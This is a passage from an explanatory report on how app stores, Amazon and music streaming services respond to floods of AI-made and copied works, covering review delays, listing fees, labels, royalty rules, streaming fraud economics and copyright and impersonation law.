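| Rejected or flagged as spam, copies or misleading | 320,000 | 371,000 | +16% |

Apple rejected more copies and spam in 2025 than the year before, but the share of submissions it rejected for these reasons stayed at about 4 percent. The new rule's effect is hard to judge from these figures because the rule covered only the last weeks of 2025 and Apple counts copies together with spam and misleading apps. The "Muse AI" impostor still reached the Mac store's top 20 in September 2026. Reviewers had let it through, although the rule gave Apple clear grounds to act.

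Rejection often only delays an app. Cult of Mac reports that more than 1.2 million of the 2025 rejections were of new apps, about twice the number of new apps that went on sale that year. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* explains that developers may submit the same app several times before Apple approves it. Many of the rejected apps must therefore have gone on sale later. With AI tools, a developer can fix some faults in minutes.

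Apple disputes that reviews have become slower. According to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*, the company said in spring 2026 that it handles 90 percent of submissions within 48 hours and takes 1.5 days on average. A human looks at every submission, with growing help from AI. These figures are compatible with developers' complaints of waiting a week or more. At 200,000 submissions a week, 20,000 take longer than 48 hours, and if the faster ones average one day, the slower ones must average about six.

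The delays do not seem to have deterred many people. The number of new apps doubled in the first half of 2026, even though Apple had blocked updates to the app-building tool Replit and removed another, called Anything. Those actions only affected tools that run as apps on an iPhone. People can still write an app on a computer with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and Apple has added support for AI agents to Xcode, its software for making apps.

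### Fewer old apps, more new ones

Google has gone further than Apple in clearing out its store. In 2023 it began requiring anyone opening a personal developer account to have their apps tested before release, and asked organisations for a D-U-N-S number, which identifies businesses (Google, *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023*, 2024). In July 2024 it banned apps that don't work or that offer hardly any content or functions, according to Stuff (2025). Google says that in 2024 it blocked 2.36 million apps that broke its rules and banned 158,000 developer accounts.

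The number of apps in the Play Store then fell by 47 percent from its level at the start of 2024, TechSpot reported in spring 2025. Google confirmed that the new rules, the testing and extra human review had contributed, according to Heise's *Google cleans up*. But they cannot explain all of the decline, because the number of apps had already dropped 18 percent in the first quarter of 2024, before the July rule existed, according to Statista's *Growth of available mobile apps in the Google Play Store worldwide*. A new EU requirement that traders publish their names and addresses is an unlikely cause, because Apple faced it too and its store did not shrink.

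The purge reduced the number of apps available in the Play Store, but developers still released 7.1 percent more new apps there in early 2025 than a year earlier, according to TechSpot. If most of the removed apps were broken or empty, users lost little choice, but nobody seems to have published how many people used them.

The purge probably also did little for developers whose apps others had copied. In Wang and colleagues' study of games, only well-made copies took players from the original, and a rule against apps that barely function leaves those copies on sale. Users still benefit, because they have fewer useless apps to search through.

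Google's testing requirement may have slowed new releases more than Apple's review has. By Demirer and colleagues' counts, monthly releases rose by less than half in the Play Store but at least doubled in the App Store. Having other people test an app takes time that AI doesn't save. But the requirement began before the AI coding boom, so there are no figures for the Play Store's growth during the boom without it. AI tools may also have led more people to make iPhone apps for other reasons.

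In 2017 Apple removed clones, other low-quality apps and old apps that no longer worked on new iPhones. New iPhone apps fell 29 percent that year, to 755,000, while new Android apps rose 17 percent, to 1.5 million, according to Price (2018). The effect of the stricter rules is hard to measure because they may explain only part of this difference. New App Store apps in 2024, long after those removals, were 46 percent below their 2016 level, which suggests that many developers were losing interest anyway. Some developers Apple refused may also have moved to Android, in which case part of the fall was a shift from one store to the other.

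### What a listing fee would do

Publishing on Amazon is free, but authors must provide a bank account and tax details that Amazon can validate (Breed, 2026, *Publishing on KDP, step by step*). If Amazon charged $20 for each new title, an AI-made book that costs $5 to produce would have to sell eight copies to break even at $3.49 a copy, up from two. A book that costs $2,000 to write and edit would have to sell about 579 copies at that price, up from 573.

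A listing fee of $20 per title adds up for a producer with many titles. If he has 1,000 AI books that each cost $5 to make and earn $10 on average, he makes a profit of $5,000 when listing is free. With the fee he would lose $15,000, so he would not list them. A novelist with one book pays $20 once, and she may well do so even if she expects to earn only $10, because she also values having her book published.

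The fee discourages titles with very low expected revenue, whoever wrote them. Hart's average novel earned about $870 by the earlier estimate, so the fee would hardly affect her. It would also do little to deter someone selling a direct copy of a bestseller, which would bring in about $1,050 if it sold 300 copies at the same royalty before the store removed it. The fee would therefore clear out books that hardly anyone reads. These clutter the search results but take the fewest sales from other authors.

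A deposit would work better against copies. The store could hold $100 per title for a year, then return it unless the title had turned out to be a knockoff. A copier whose book earned $50 before its removal would lose money. An honest author would lose almost nothing, provided she could spare the $100 for a year and the store did not mistake her book for a copy.

There is little evidence on how real listing fees affect supply. Valve's game store, Steam, has charged $100 for each new game since June 2017 and refunds it once the game has earned $1,000. But the fee replaced a system in which players voted on which games to let in. Getting onto Steam became easier overall and more games came out, so the case doesn't show what a fee does by itself. Apple's $99 annual fee is a poor guide too, because developers pay it per account. A developer with one app pays $99 a year for it, while a developer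 with a hundred pays 99 cents per app, which is the reverse of what would deter mass production.

### Authors who say Amazon closed their accounts by mistake

Stricter enforcement also harms people who did nothing wrong. In *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (2026), the podcaster Thomas Umstattd describes authors who suddenly find all their books gone from Amazon and their royalties withheld. They get an explanation too vague to answer. He says this is happening more often than ever and blames automated systems.

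His guest, Lesley Hensell, co-founded a consulting firm that helps sellers and authors recover suspended accounts. She said that once a knockoff has built up some sales, the copyist can report the original book as the infringing one, and Amazon may believe the copyist and suspend the author. She therefore advises authors to look for copies, report them early, and argue that they cause "confusion for buyers", which she thinks Amazon cares about more than infringement. Umstattd recommends registering the copyright, because the dated certificate shows Amazon who wrote the book. He also says rivals can send fake page reads to an author's books so that Amazon's systems flag the account.

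Amazon reverses some account terminations. *KDP Account Suspended or Under Review* (Larson, 2026) draws on records that include two terminated accounts, and Amazon later restored both.

Identity checks can also be hard for some authors to pass. An author with a visual impairment, a learning disability and shaky hands after a stroke started the petition *Stop Amazon KDP identity confirmation enforcement* because they found it nearly impossible to take a photo clear enough for Amazon. In an update, *Authors, we're almost at 100 signatures*, K W (2026) complained of locked accounts and valid IDs that Amazon rejected.

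None of this shows how common the mistakes are. Hensell's firm earns money from suspensions, and people whose accounts Amazon closed for good reason also say they are innocent. The petition had fewer than 100 signatures 20 months after the checks began, which could mean that few authors had trouble or that few had heard of it. Amazon could clarify this by publishing how many accounts it closes each year and how many it restores on appeal.

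The cost to each author is easier to estimate. Someone who earns $2,000 a month from Amazon and gets her account back after six weeks loses about $3,000, and her books may fall in the sales rankings. Authors who sell ebooks only through Amazon, as its subscription programme requires, have no ebook income from other stores during the closure. A copyist whose one knockoff has already sold its 300 copies loses almost nothing when Amazon closes his account. Amazon could limit the harm by leaving the author's other books on sale and freezing only new uploads and disputed royalties while an employee looks into the case.

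## Do labels, lower visibility and payment rules change what copies earn?

Payment rules can make fake plays unprofitable, and leaving AI tracks out of recommendations probably limits how many people hear them. Public labels seem to lower people's opinion of a work more than their spending on it. None of these measures has visibly reduced the number of AI works uploaded. Most of the evidence comes from music, where services can detect AI recordings much more reliably than bookstores can detect AI text.

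### What Deezer did and what changed

Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and does not pay for artificial plays. It has also labelled AI tracks for listeners since June 2025.

Deezer (2026) counted more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) puts the company's total at 42 million by August 2026. The increase works out to nearly 118,000 tracks a day over the first eight months of 2026, well above the number of AI tracks arriving each day, so Deezer probably also flagged many that were already in its catalogue.

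Deezer still pays ordinary royalties on AI tracks with real listeners. The company says that keeping such tracks available but paying nothing for them is a possible future step that needs "careful consideration".

In October 2026 Deezer announced a switch, due before the end of the year, that will remove AI tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), a survey of 9,000 people for Deezer, 41 percent of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music. If they all used the switch and non-fraudulent plays of AI tracks fell by 41 percent, the lost plays would make up less than 0.2 percent of all streams. The real effect would probably be smaller, since people who want the switch are unlikely to play much AI music on purpose.

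AI uploads more than quadrupled between April 2025 and October 2026 despite these measures. AI tracks' share of streams also rose but stayed low. In June 2025 Deezer estimated that AI tracks made up about 0.5 percent of streams and that up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent, so genuine plays were roughly 0.15 percent of all streams. The same calculation for 2026 gives 0.15 to 0.45 percent, so the genuine share may have tripled or stayed the same.

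Deezer's chief executive said that nearly half of the people who come to it from other services had AI tracks in their playlists, according to Music Week's *Deezer launches online AI music detector covering 20 streaming platforms*. By October 2026 the figure was almost 57 percent of more than 53,000 newcomers. One track is enough to count, so the share can be high even if AI music is rare. If three songs in every 1,000 were AI-made and people saved songs at random, about 57 percent of libraries with 280 songs would contain at least one AI track.

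### Why the uploads kept coming

The usual explanation for why producers send AI tracks even to services that won't pay for them is that distributors deliver each track to dozens of services, often for a flat yearly fee, so leaving one out saves nothing. Suppose a producer pays $25 a year to distribute 1,000 AI tracks, which earn $100 in total. If Deezer accounts for 2 percent of that income and refuses to pay, he loses $2 and still makes $73 after the fee.

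Tidal, another small streaming service, provides a test of this explanation. At the end of June 2026, it announced that it would label wholly AI-made tracks and stop paying for them (Constantin, 2026, *TIDAL will cut off royalties for AI-generated music*). This went further than Deezer's policy because it applied to genuine plays as well as fraudulent ones. But a small human contribution was enough to keep a song eligible for royalties, according to AfterDawn's *Tidal stops paying AI music creators* (2026).

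AI tracks kept arriving at Tidal. In late November it said they had made up more than 43 percent of submissions over the previous 90 days, all of which fell after the announcement. *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (Landymore, 2026) reports up to 85,000 AI tracks a day. Deezer, which still pays for honest plays, receives nearly 90,000. If 85,000 is 43 percent of submissions, Tidal receives about 200,000 tracks a day in total, compared with roughly 180,000 at Deezer. The two services therefore seem to get similar deliveries whatever they pay.

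This supports the distributor explanation but doesn't prove it, because many uploaders may be hobbyists who never expected any money and would behave the same way. Robert Andersen, who runs Tidal, says 96 percent of AI songs get no plays. Demonetising those songs changes nobody's income, and a producer whose songs have never been played may not know the rule exists.

Tidal has given up on demonetisation as its main measure. From 9 December 2026 it will ban wholly AI-made music and delete about 29 million tracks, according to *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026). *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) puts the number at roughly 27 million and reports that Tidal will also block distributors from delivering such tracks. This could affect other services if distributors respond by screening every track before sending it anywhere. But distributors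 could instead stop sending AI tracks to Tidal and continue uploading them elsewhere as before.

It is impossible to say how much of the low listening to AI tracks on Deezer is due to its own measures, because Deezer applied them to all its users and no similar service without such measures has published comparable figures over time. Digital Music News compared disclosures from Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify in November 2026 and found largely similar levels of listening. If listening is just as low on services with looser rules, most people were probably not going to play these tracks anyway. Deezer could test this by letting AI tracks back into the recommendations of a randomly chosen 1 percent of its users for a month.

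### What Spotify hides and what it removes

Spotify allows AI music and pays for genuine plays of it, but it has been making tracks it considers low-effort less visible. In the year to October 2026, it removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations (Houghton, 2026, *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*). Many of them remain in the catalogue and can still earn money from people who search for them, or from bots. Spotify has not published what the tracks earned before and after the change.

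Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had deleted 75 million tracks in the previous 12 months. Reports from October 2026 give the same figure for the past year, but they are probably repeating the old one.

In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that don't represent a real person, and the badges began appearing in mid-September. Artists can declare themselves, and Spotify's reviewers add the badge to others, starting with those who have a sizeable audience. By default, Spotify does not recommend artists with the badge to people who don't follow them. Reviewers look for photorealistic AI-generated identities rather than AI-made music, so a producer who uses a cartoon or an abstract logo might avoid the badge.

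Direct copies need a different measure, because someone who puts a fake album on a real musician's page benefits from that musician's existing followers. Spotify's Artist Profile Protection lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profile. It would have kept *Orca* off Emily Portman's page if she had switched it on. McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, reports that Spotify plans to offer it to all artists by the end of 2026. The feature doesn't stop a song like "I Run", which used no artist's name, or a copyist who opens a new profile with a slightly different spelling.

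### Labels that buyers see and labels they don't

Amazon requires self-publishers to say whether a book's text, images or translation came from an AI tool, even if they edited the output heavily. They don't have to disclose using AI only to brainstorm or edit their own writing. Amazon doesn't publish this information, so the rule could reduce what AI books earn only if Amazon itself used the answers, for example to rank books or to decide which accounts to check.

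Public labels can change buyers' choices, though the size of the effect depends on what researchers measure. In 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that readers rated the same creative writing about 6 percent lower on average when told that AI, rather than a person, had written it.

In 2025 the economist Martin Abel and a colleague reported an experiment in which about 650 people read the start of a short story written by ChatGPT. Half were told that AI had written it and half that a human had. Those told it was AI's work judged the story more harshly, but they gave up as much money and time to read the ending as the others did. Even so, nearly 40 percent of the participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI.

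People's stated dislike of AI writing therefore seems a poor guide to what they will pay for it. Labels did lower what people would pay for AI songs in the replay experiment reported by ProMarket, but stock-image customers bought labelled AI images in large numbers. A study by the analytics firm Luminate, cited in NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), found falling interest in AI music, especially among younger listeners.

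None of these experiments tested a label on a direct copy. A buyer who sees an "AI-generated" label on a fake biography learns how it was made, but not the more useful fact that the person on the cover had nothing to do with it. Amazon's notice that a summary is not a substitute for the original addresses that problem more directly.

### When honesty pays

Most labels rely on creators to disclose that they used AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, by Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), models a platform that requires disclosure and has a detector that sometimes fails. Each creator makes one work, either by hand or with AI at lower cost, and those who use AI either disclose it or hide it.

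The platform keeps a share r of revenue. An AI work is worth v to viewers who don't know how it was made, compared with 1 for a handmade work. Viewers who see the label value it at only a fraction f of v. An honest creator therefore earns:

(1 − r) × f × v − cost of using AI

A creator who hides it gets caught with probability β, which is the detector's accuracy. Viewers then value the work at f × k × v, where k is a further discount for dishonesty, and the creator also pays a penalty p. Someone who isn't caught gets the full value v. The expected earnings are:

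(1 − r) × [β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v] − cost of using AI

The cost of using AI is the same in both cases and drops out of the comparison. Honesty pays if:

f > [(1 − β) × v − β × p] ÷ [v × (1 − β × k)]

The table shows how much of its value a labelled AI work must keep before honest labelling pays. The figures are for a work as good as a handmade one (v = 1), with k = 0.8, the value Wu and colleagues use in their illustrations. A penalty of 0.2 is a fifth of the revenue from a handmade work.

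| Detector accuracy | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 54% |
| 80% | 56% | 11% |
| 90% | 36% | honesty always pays |

If labels lowered sales by only 6 percent, the same amount they lowered ratings in the writing experiments, sellers would earn more by labelling honestly in every row, even without a penalty. But a seller of fake biographies who labelled them truthfully might lose nearly every buyer. With f close to zero and a detector that is right 60 percent of the time, honest labelling earns more only if the penalty exceeds two-thirds of a normal work's revenue. At 90 percent accuracy, a penalty of about 11 percent of that revenue is enough.

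The same formula shows why an author loses no income by honestly answering Amazon's private question about AI use. Buyers never see the answer, so f is 1, and hiding the AI gains her nothing while risking a penalty. She would lie only if she thought Amazon might later publish the answers or hold them against her.

Some creators who would have to label their AI work go back to working by hand. Suppose the platform takes a 30 percent cut, a handmade work costs 0.5 to make, AI halves that cost and the detector is right 60 percent of the time. Creators' audiences differ in how much they dislike AI, with that dislike spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. If the platform relies only on its detector, about 60 percent of creators use AI. If it requires disclosure and sets the penalty for hiding AI use at about 11 percent of a handmade work's revenue, nobody hides it and 36 percent use AI. Compared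 with using the detector alone, the platform's income rises by about 5 percent, but creators' total profit falls by about 11 percent.

Wu and colleagues prove that, in their model, disclosure always lowers creators' total profit. The platform gains only when AI is moderately good and saves a moderate amount. As AI improves, the penalty that maximizes the platform's profit falls, eventually to zero, because a label then mainly lowers the value of works viewers would have enjoyed. For the same reason, once AI works are valuable enough, a more accurate detector reduces the platform's profit. A store that depends on commissions may therefore have less reason to enforce its label as AI works get better.

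The model is more lenient to creators in one way than real stores, which have closed some authors' accounts. In the model, a human whose work the detector flags by mistake can appeal for free and always wins. The model also leaves out people who upload hundreds of works, for whom a penalty on each title matters less than the risk of losing the account.

### Spotify's minimum and its fines

Since early 2024 Spotify has paid royalties on a recording only if the track had at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. It divides the money that tracks below the minimum would have earned among the tracks that qualify. When Spotify announced the rule, it said the tracks below the minimum earned an average of three cents a month each and took about 0.5 percent of the royalty pool. Spotify paid the music industry $10 billion in 2024, according to its *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION*,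 so the rule moves at most about $50 million a year.

The 1,000-play minimum hurts producers who earn from very large numbers of barely played tracks. Someone with 1,000 AI tracks that each get 500 plays a year would have earned about $1,500 a year at 0.3 cents a play, and now earns nothing. The minimum would not have stopped Michael Smith, who planned to give each of 10,000 songs 66 plays a day, or about 24,000 a year. Fraudsters who play each song a few thousand times, the pattern WIPO describes, also exceed the minimum. The rule only limits how thinly they can spread the plays, since 10 million fake plays can now earn money on at most 10,000 tracks.

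Small human artists lose under the same rule. A folk singer whose ten-song album gets 900 plays a song would have earned about $27 a year and now gets nothing from Spotify for the recordings. Spotify argued that small sums often never reached musicians, because distributors set minimum withdrawals and banks charge fees. That argument is fair for an artist owed three cents a month, but a singer with several albums just below the minimum could lose more than $100 a year. Musicians above the minimum gain about 0.5%, or $250 for one who earns $50,000 from Spotify.

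Fines target fraud more precisely. In 2024, Spotify began charging labels and distributors for each track whose plays it finds to be overwhelmingly artificial, reportedly about €10 a track. Distributors often pass the charge on. At 66 plays a day, one of Smith's songs would earn about $6 a month. If Spotify withheld that $6 and charged $10 for each song it caught, the fraud would lose money once Spotify caught more than 37.5 percent of the songs. The fine could therefore be effective even with mediocre detection, unlike withholding royalties alone. But a musician who pays for promotion without knowing that the promoter uses bots can be fined too.

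Spotify also stops recommending accounts that use certain tricks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*. These include mass uploads, duplicates of one track under different details, and songs just over 30 seconds long, the point at which a play starts to earn money. A bot could play such songs about 2,800 times a day, more than four times as many plays as Smith's accounts managed. Hiding the songs from recommendations won't stop this, because a bot plays whatever songs it is programmed to play. The filter is more useful against spam that depends on real people hearing it by accident.

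### Paying by each listener's own plays

A streaming service that pays by listener divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played, so a bot account can direct only its own fee to the tracks it plays.

Suppose three accounts each pay $10 a month and the service puts $7 of each fee towards royalties. One listener plays a folk singer 100 times, and another plays a pop star 400 times. The third account is a bot that plays its owner's tracks 19,500 times.

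| Monthly royalties | Shared pool, no bot | Shared pool with bot | Payment by listener with bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk singer | $2.80 | $0.11 | $7.00 |
| Pop star | $11.20 | $0.42 | $7.00 |
| Bot's owner | – | $20.48 | $7.00 |

With a shared pool, the bot's owner more than doubles his $10. With payment by listener, he gets back $7 and loses $3, however many songs the bot plays, and the singer and the star each get $7 whether or not the bot exists. The singer and the star lose so much in the shared pool because the example has only two genuine listeners, but with payment by listener the fraudster would still get back at most $7 if there were two million.

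Payment by listener doesn't prevent every fraud. A fraudster who breaks into a real subscriber's account doesn't pay the fee himself, and he can take part of the $7 that would have gone to the artists that person plays. A free trial or a stolen card could also make the scheme profitable if the service still pays royalties on the account. But the fraudster needs a new account for every few dollars, so stealing millions takes much more work.

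A service could instead keep the shared pool and cap how many plays count from each account. With a cap of 1,000 a month in this example, the bot's owner would still receive $14, a profit of $4.

Even without bots, payment by listener moves money from the pop star to the folk singer in the example, because the singer's fan plays less music, so each of the fan's plays is worth more. In 2021 the Centre national de la musique, a French public body, published estimates of this shift based on listening on Deezer and Spotify in France. The ten most-played artists would lose about 17 percent of their streaming royalties. Classical music would gain 24 percent and rap would lose 21 percent. Artists outside the top 10,000 would gain 5.2 percent on average, but most earn so little from streaming that this comes to at most a few euros a year each.

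The case for payment by listener therefore rests more on reducing fraud than on helping struggling musicians. SoundCloud, which is popular with independent musicians, adopted a version of it in 2021. The largest services have kept the shared pool. Changing it would require agreement from record companies, and some of their biggest stars would lose money.

Deezer campaigned for payment by listener for years, but in 2023 it agreed a different system with Universal Music, the largest record company, starting in France. The new system still uses a shared pool, but each play counts double if the artist has at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different listeners. Plays also count for more when the listener chose the song, for example by searching for it, than when an algorithm picked it.

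Counting most plays twice hardly raises the income of the artists who qualify, because the pool of money stays the same size. If 95 percent of plays qualify, those artists earn about 2.6 percent more, while everyone below the threshold earns 49 percent less per play. Most AI tracks fall below the threshold, but so do new bands and amateur musicians. At 0.3 cents a play, a musician with 900 plays a month would get about $1.38 instead of $2.70.

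The threshold measures the size of an artist's audience, not whether the artist is human. The Velvet Sundown, which had a million monthly listeners on Spotify, would have passed it easily. Smith could also have met it by having 500 of his 1,040 bot accounts play an invented artist twice a month. But the rule would at least have made his fraud easier to spot, because hundreds of accounts that all play the same unknown artists stand out more than one account that plays a single artist all day.

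## What can copyright and impersonation law do for original creators?

Creators can use copyright to get a close copy taken off sale and sometimes to win damages from the person who made it. Copyright does little about a knockoff that borrows only a title or a name, and it gives authors no claim against someone whose AI novel copies nobody. Authors worried about a flood of AI-made substitutes have therefore sued the AI companies, arguing partly that training on their books made it possible. No court seems to have decided a case on that argument yet. Most of the law below is American, because most of the big stores and lawsuits are in the United States.

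### What copyright covers in a knockoff

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce a work, distribute copies and make derivative works for their lifetime plus 70 years, according to the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026). It protects expression, meaning the particular words, notes or images the author chose, but anyone may reuse the facts and ideas.

The copyist who sold Sarah Kendzior's book almost word for word clearly infringed her copyright. Rewording doesn't make a copy lawful, because courts ask whether two works are substantially similar in the parts that copyright protects. Stephanie Land would therefore have a strong claim against the reworded "biography" of her. But the fake biography of Kashmir Hill mixed public facts with generic remarks, and Hill has no copyright in either. Copyright usually doesn't protect titles, so a copyist can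 give a colouring book nearly the same name as Andrew Shaffer's without infringing.

Summaries fall in between. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against the publisher of a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* that retold eight episodes in detail. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the authors' case against OpenAI in New York, refused to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT's detailed summaries of novels infringe. A summary of a novel takes a good deal of what the novelist created, because she invented the plot and characters. The journalist Joseph Cox has a weaker claim against a summary of *Dark Wire*, because he can't own the events he reported.

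Copyright doesn't protect style, so anyone can legally sell a new story in Margaret Atwood's style that uses none of her passages or characters. It can also be hard to show that an AI picture copies enough of a particular original to infringe. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed, for now, a freelance artist's claim that Hachette had used AI to make covers for Sandra Brown's novels based on his work. He had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

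American copyright law expressly allows imitation of recordings. The copyright in a recording covers only the recorded sounds, so an AI voice that resembles Jorja Smith's doesn't infringe her label's recordings. The AI versions of King Gizzard's songs could infringe the separate copyright in the songs themselves.

Copyright protects an app's code and artwork but not its rules and functions. In 2012 a federal court found that a Tetris clone infringed because it copied the look of the pieces and the board, although anyone may make a game about fitting falling blocks together. A copyist who has an AI tool write new code and draw new graphics can avoid most of these restrictions.

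### Complaints and lawsuits

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website can avoid paying damages for its users' infringements if it promptly removes the material after the copyright owner complains. This gives stores a strong reason to handle copyright complaints, and it probably explains why Amazon asked Jane Friedman which of her works the fake books had infringed. Federal law has no similar procedure for misuse of a person's name.

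If the copyist objects to the removal, the website can restore the work after about two weeks unless the owner sues. American authors have to register their copyright before they can sue. An author who registered early enough can claim damages without proving lost sales, up to $150,000 for each work if the copying was deliberate.

Since 2022 authors have also had a cheaper option, the Copyright Claims Board, which charges $100 and can award up to $15,000 for each infringed work. But the accused can decline to take part, and the board cannot hear claims against people outside the United States.

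Even if the penalty were always $15,000, a knockoff that earned $1,050 before its removal would lose money on average only if the copyist's chance of having to pay were more than about 7 percent. The real chance is probably much lower, since many copyists use false names and authors seldom find out who they are. Nobody seems to have measured whether copyright claims reduce the number of knockoffs.

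### Names and voices

Trademark law protects names and logos that identify who made a product. An author's name can qualify if readers know it as a brand, which is why Friedman hired a lawyer to register hers. A series title can also qualify, but the title of a single book generally cannot.

Federal law forbids misleading customers about who made or approved a product, even if no trademark is registered. This rule applies well to the books that named Friedman as their author, but poorly to an unauthorised biography, because a publisher is allowed to put the subject's name on the cover to say whom the book is about. Hill therefore had little legal ground for complaint unless the book defamed her or its cover suggested that she had approved it.

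In the United States, voices are protected mainly by state law. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that Ford had wronged the singer Bette Midler under California law by hiring someone to imitate her in a car advertisement. Ford had permission to use the song, and copyright did not cover her voice.

Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. It protects a person's recognisable voice, whether real or simulated, and forbids distributing a simulated voice without permission, not just using one in an advertisement. It also covers software whose main purpose is to make such imitations. The act could apply to a case like "I Run" if a court agreed that listeners could identify the voice as Smith's.

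A July 2025 ruling in New York shows how much depends on state law. Two voice actors accused the company Lovo of selling AI clones of their voices. The judge dismissed their federal trademark claims but allowed claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws to go ahead.

Congress has considered the NO FAKES Act, a proposed national law that would let people control digital replicas of their voice and likeness and require websites to remove unauthorised ones after a complaint. In September 2026, the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) still listed a federal framework for digital replicas among the measures the President had encouraged Congress to consider.

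Until Congress acts, a store may face little legal risk if it ignores a complaint about an imitated voice. Federal law protects websites from most claims over what their users post. Intellectual property claims are an exception, but appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state rights in a name or voice.

English musicians such as Emily Portman have even less protection, because English law has traditionally recognised no general right in a name or voice. Portman would have to show that the fake albums misled the public into thinking they were hers and that this damaged her. She could probably do that, but a lawsuit would cost far more than the lost royalties.

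No one has measured how these laws affect the number of impostors. Researchers could study Tennessee's law, but the effect of a state law would be very hard to detect in upload figures for services that operate worldwide.

### Why authors sue the AI companies

Other romance writers have no copyright claim against Coral Hart for competing with them. But AI companies copied millions of books to train their models, and American law forbids such copying unless it is fair use. Courts decide that by weighing four factors:

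1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

Courts also ask under the first factor whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose. Judges have mostly found that training a chatbot is transformative, so the fourth factor has become the authors' best chance of winning.

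In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office said training could harm the market for a work through lost sales, lost licence fees and dilution, according to IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright* (2026). The office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory" but thought the speed and scale at which AI produces content could justify the theory, as the law firm Troutman (2025) explains. Under this theory, thousands of AI novels can harm the market for a novelist's book even if none of them resembles it.

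Judge Vince Chhabria adopted similar reasoning the following month in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors sued Meta over training its Llama models. He thought companies would often have to pay for the books they train on, because their models could flood the market and weaken the incentive to write. He expected the harm to vary. AI novels would hardly hurt Agatha Christie's sales, he wrote, but they could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

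Meta won anyway, because the authors who sued had barely argued market dilution and had offered no useful evidence of it. The lawyers Winters and Mechling (2025) note that, according to the judge, any "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" would have allowed that part of the case to continue.

### The case against dilution

Two days before the Kadrey ruling, Judge William Alsup rejected the same idea in another case brought by authors, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared their complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works.

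The Justice Department developed this objection in its statement supporting OpenAI. Its lawyers argue that market harm counts only when a use gives the public a substitute for the author's own expression, and that training shows the public nothing. A genre is an idea that nobody owns, so copyright doesn't protect an author from losing sales to other books in the genre. The lawyers point out that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and say that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed him money whenever she published.

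The Didion example is a good answer to the claim that learning from a book is itself wrong, but it is weaker against the Copyright Office's reasoning, which depends on speed and scale. Didion could not write 200 novels in a year, whereas thousands of people can each use a model to produce that many.

A bigger difficulty for authors is that the harm comes from AI-made books as a whole, while each author sues over her own books. If Meta had left one novelist's work out of its training data, Llama would write almost equally good romances and she would face the same competition. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) makes the related point that individual rights are a poor fit for collective harms, though he allows that "indirect expressive substitution" could count in some circumstances. One example might be a model fine-tuned on a single author's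 books, since leaving her work out would change what it writes.

Entertainment unions opposing OpenAI quoted an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that the better the company's models became, "the more worried genre fiction authors will become" about losing sales on Amazon. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, contrasts this with replies from Authors Alliance, a writers' group that supports fair use, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition". The foundation argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to stop readers from buying other people's romances.

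Earlier surges in cheap work did not always hurt creators. Successful authors earned extra money by selling paperback rights, though publishers had feared that paperbacks would drive serious hardcover authors out of the market, according to Lawfare. The comparison with AI is only partial, because paperbacks were often reprints that earned those same authors money. Authors whose books trained a model earn nothing from the AI novels it produces unless a licence requires payment.

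### How courts treated dilution in 2026

The most important appeal of the year left the question open. On 29 September the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the legal-research startup ROSS had not made fair use of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database, when it used them to train a rival search engine. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law in court opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS competed directly with Westlaw, and its AI only returned passages from existing court opinions. A group including writers' unions had urged the court to recognise dilution, but it is much easier to rule against a direct competitor than against a chatbot that helps people write romances.

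The fullest argument over dilution is in the OpenAI case, which combines claims by authors, publishers and news organisations. Kang counts 56 briefs filed by outsiders, 29 for the plaintiffs and 19 for the defendants, and at least 44 of the 56 discussed dilution.

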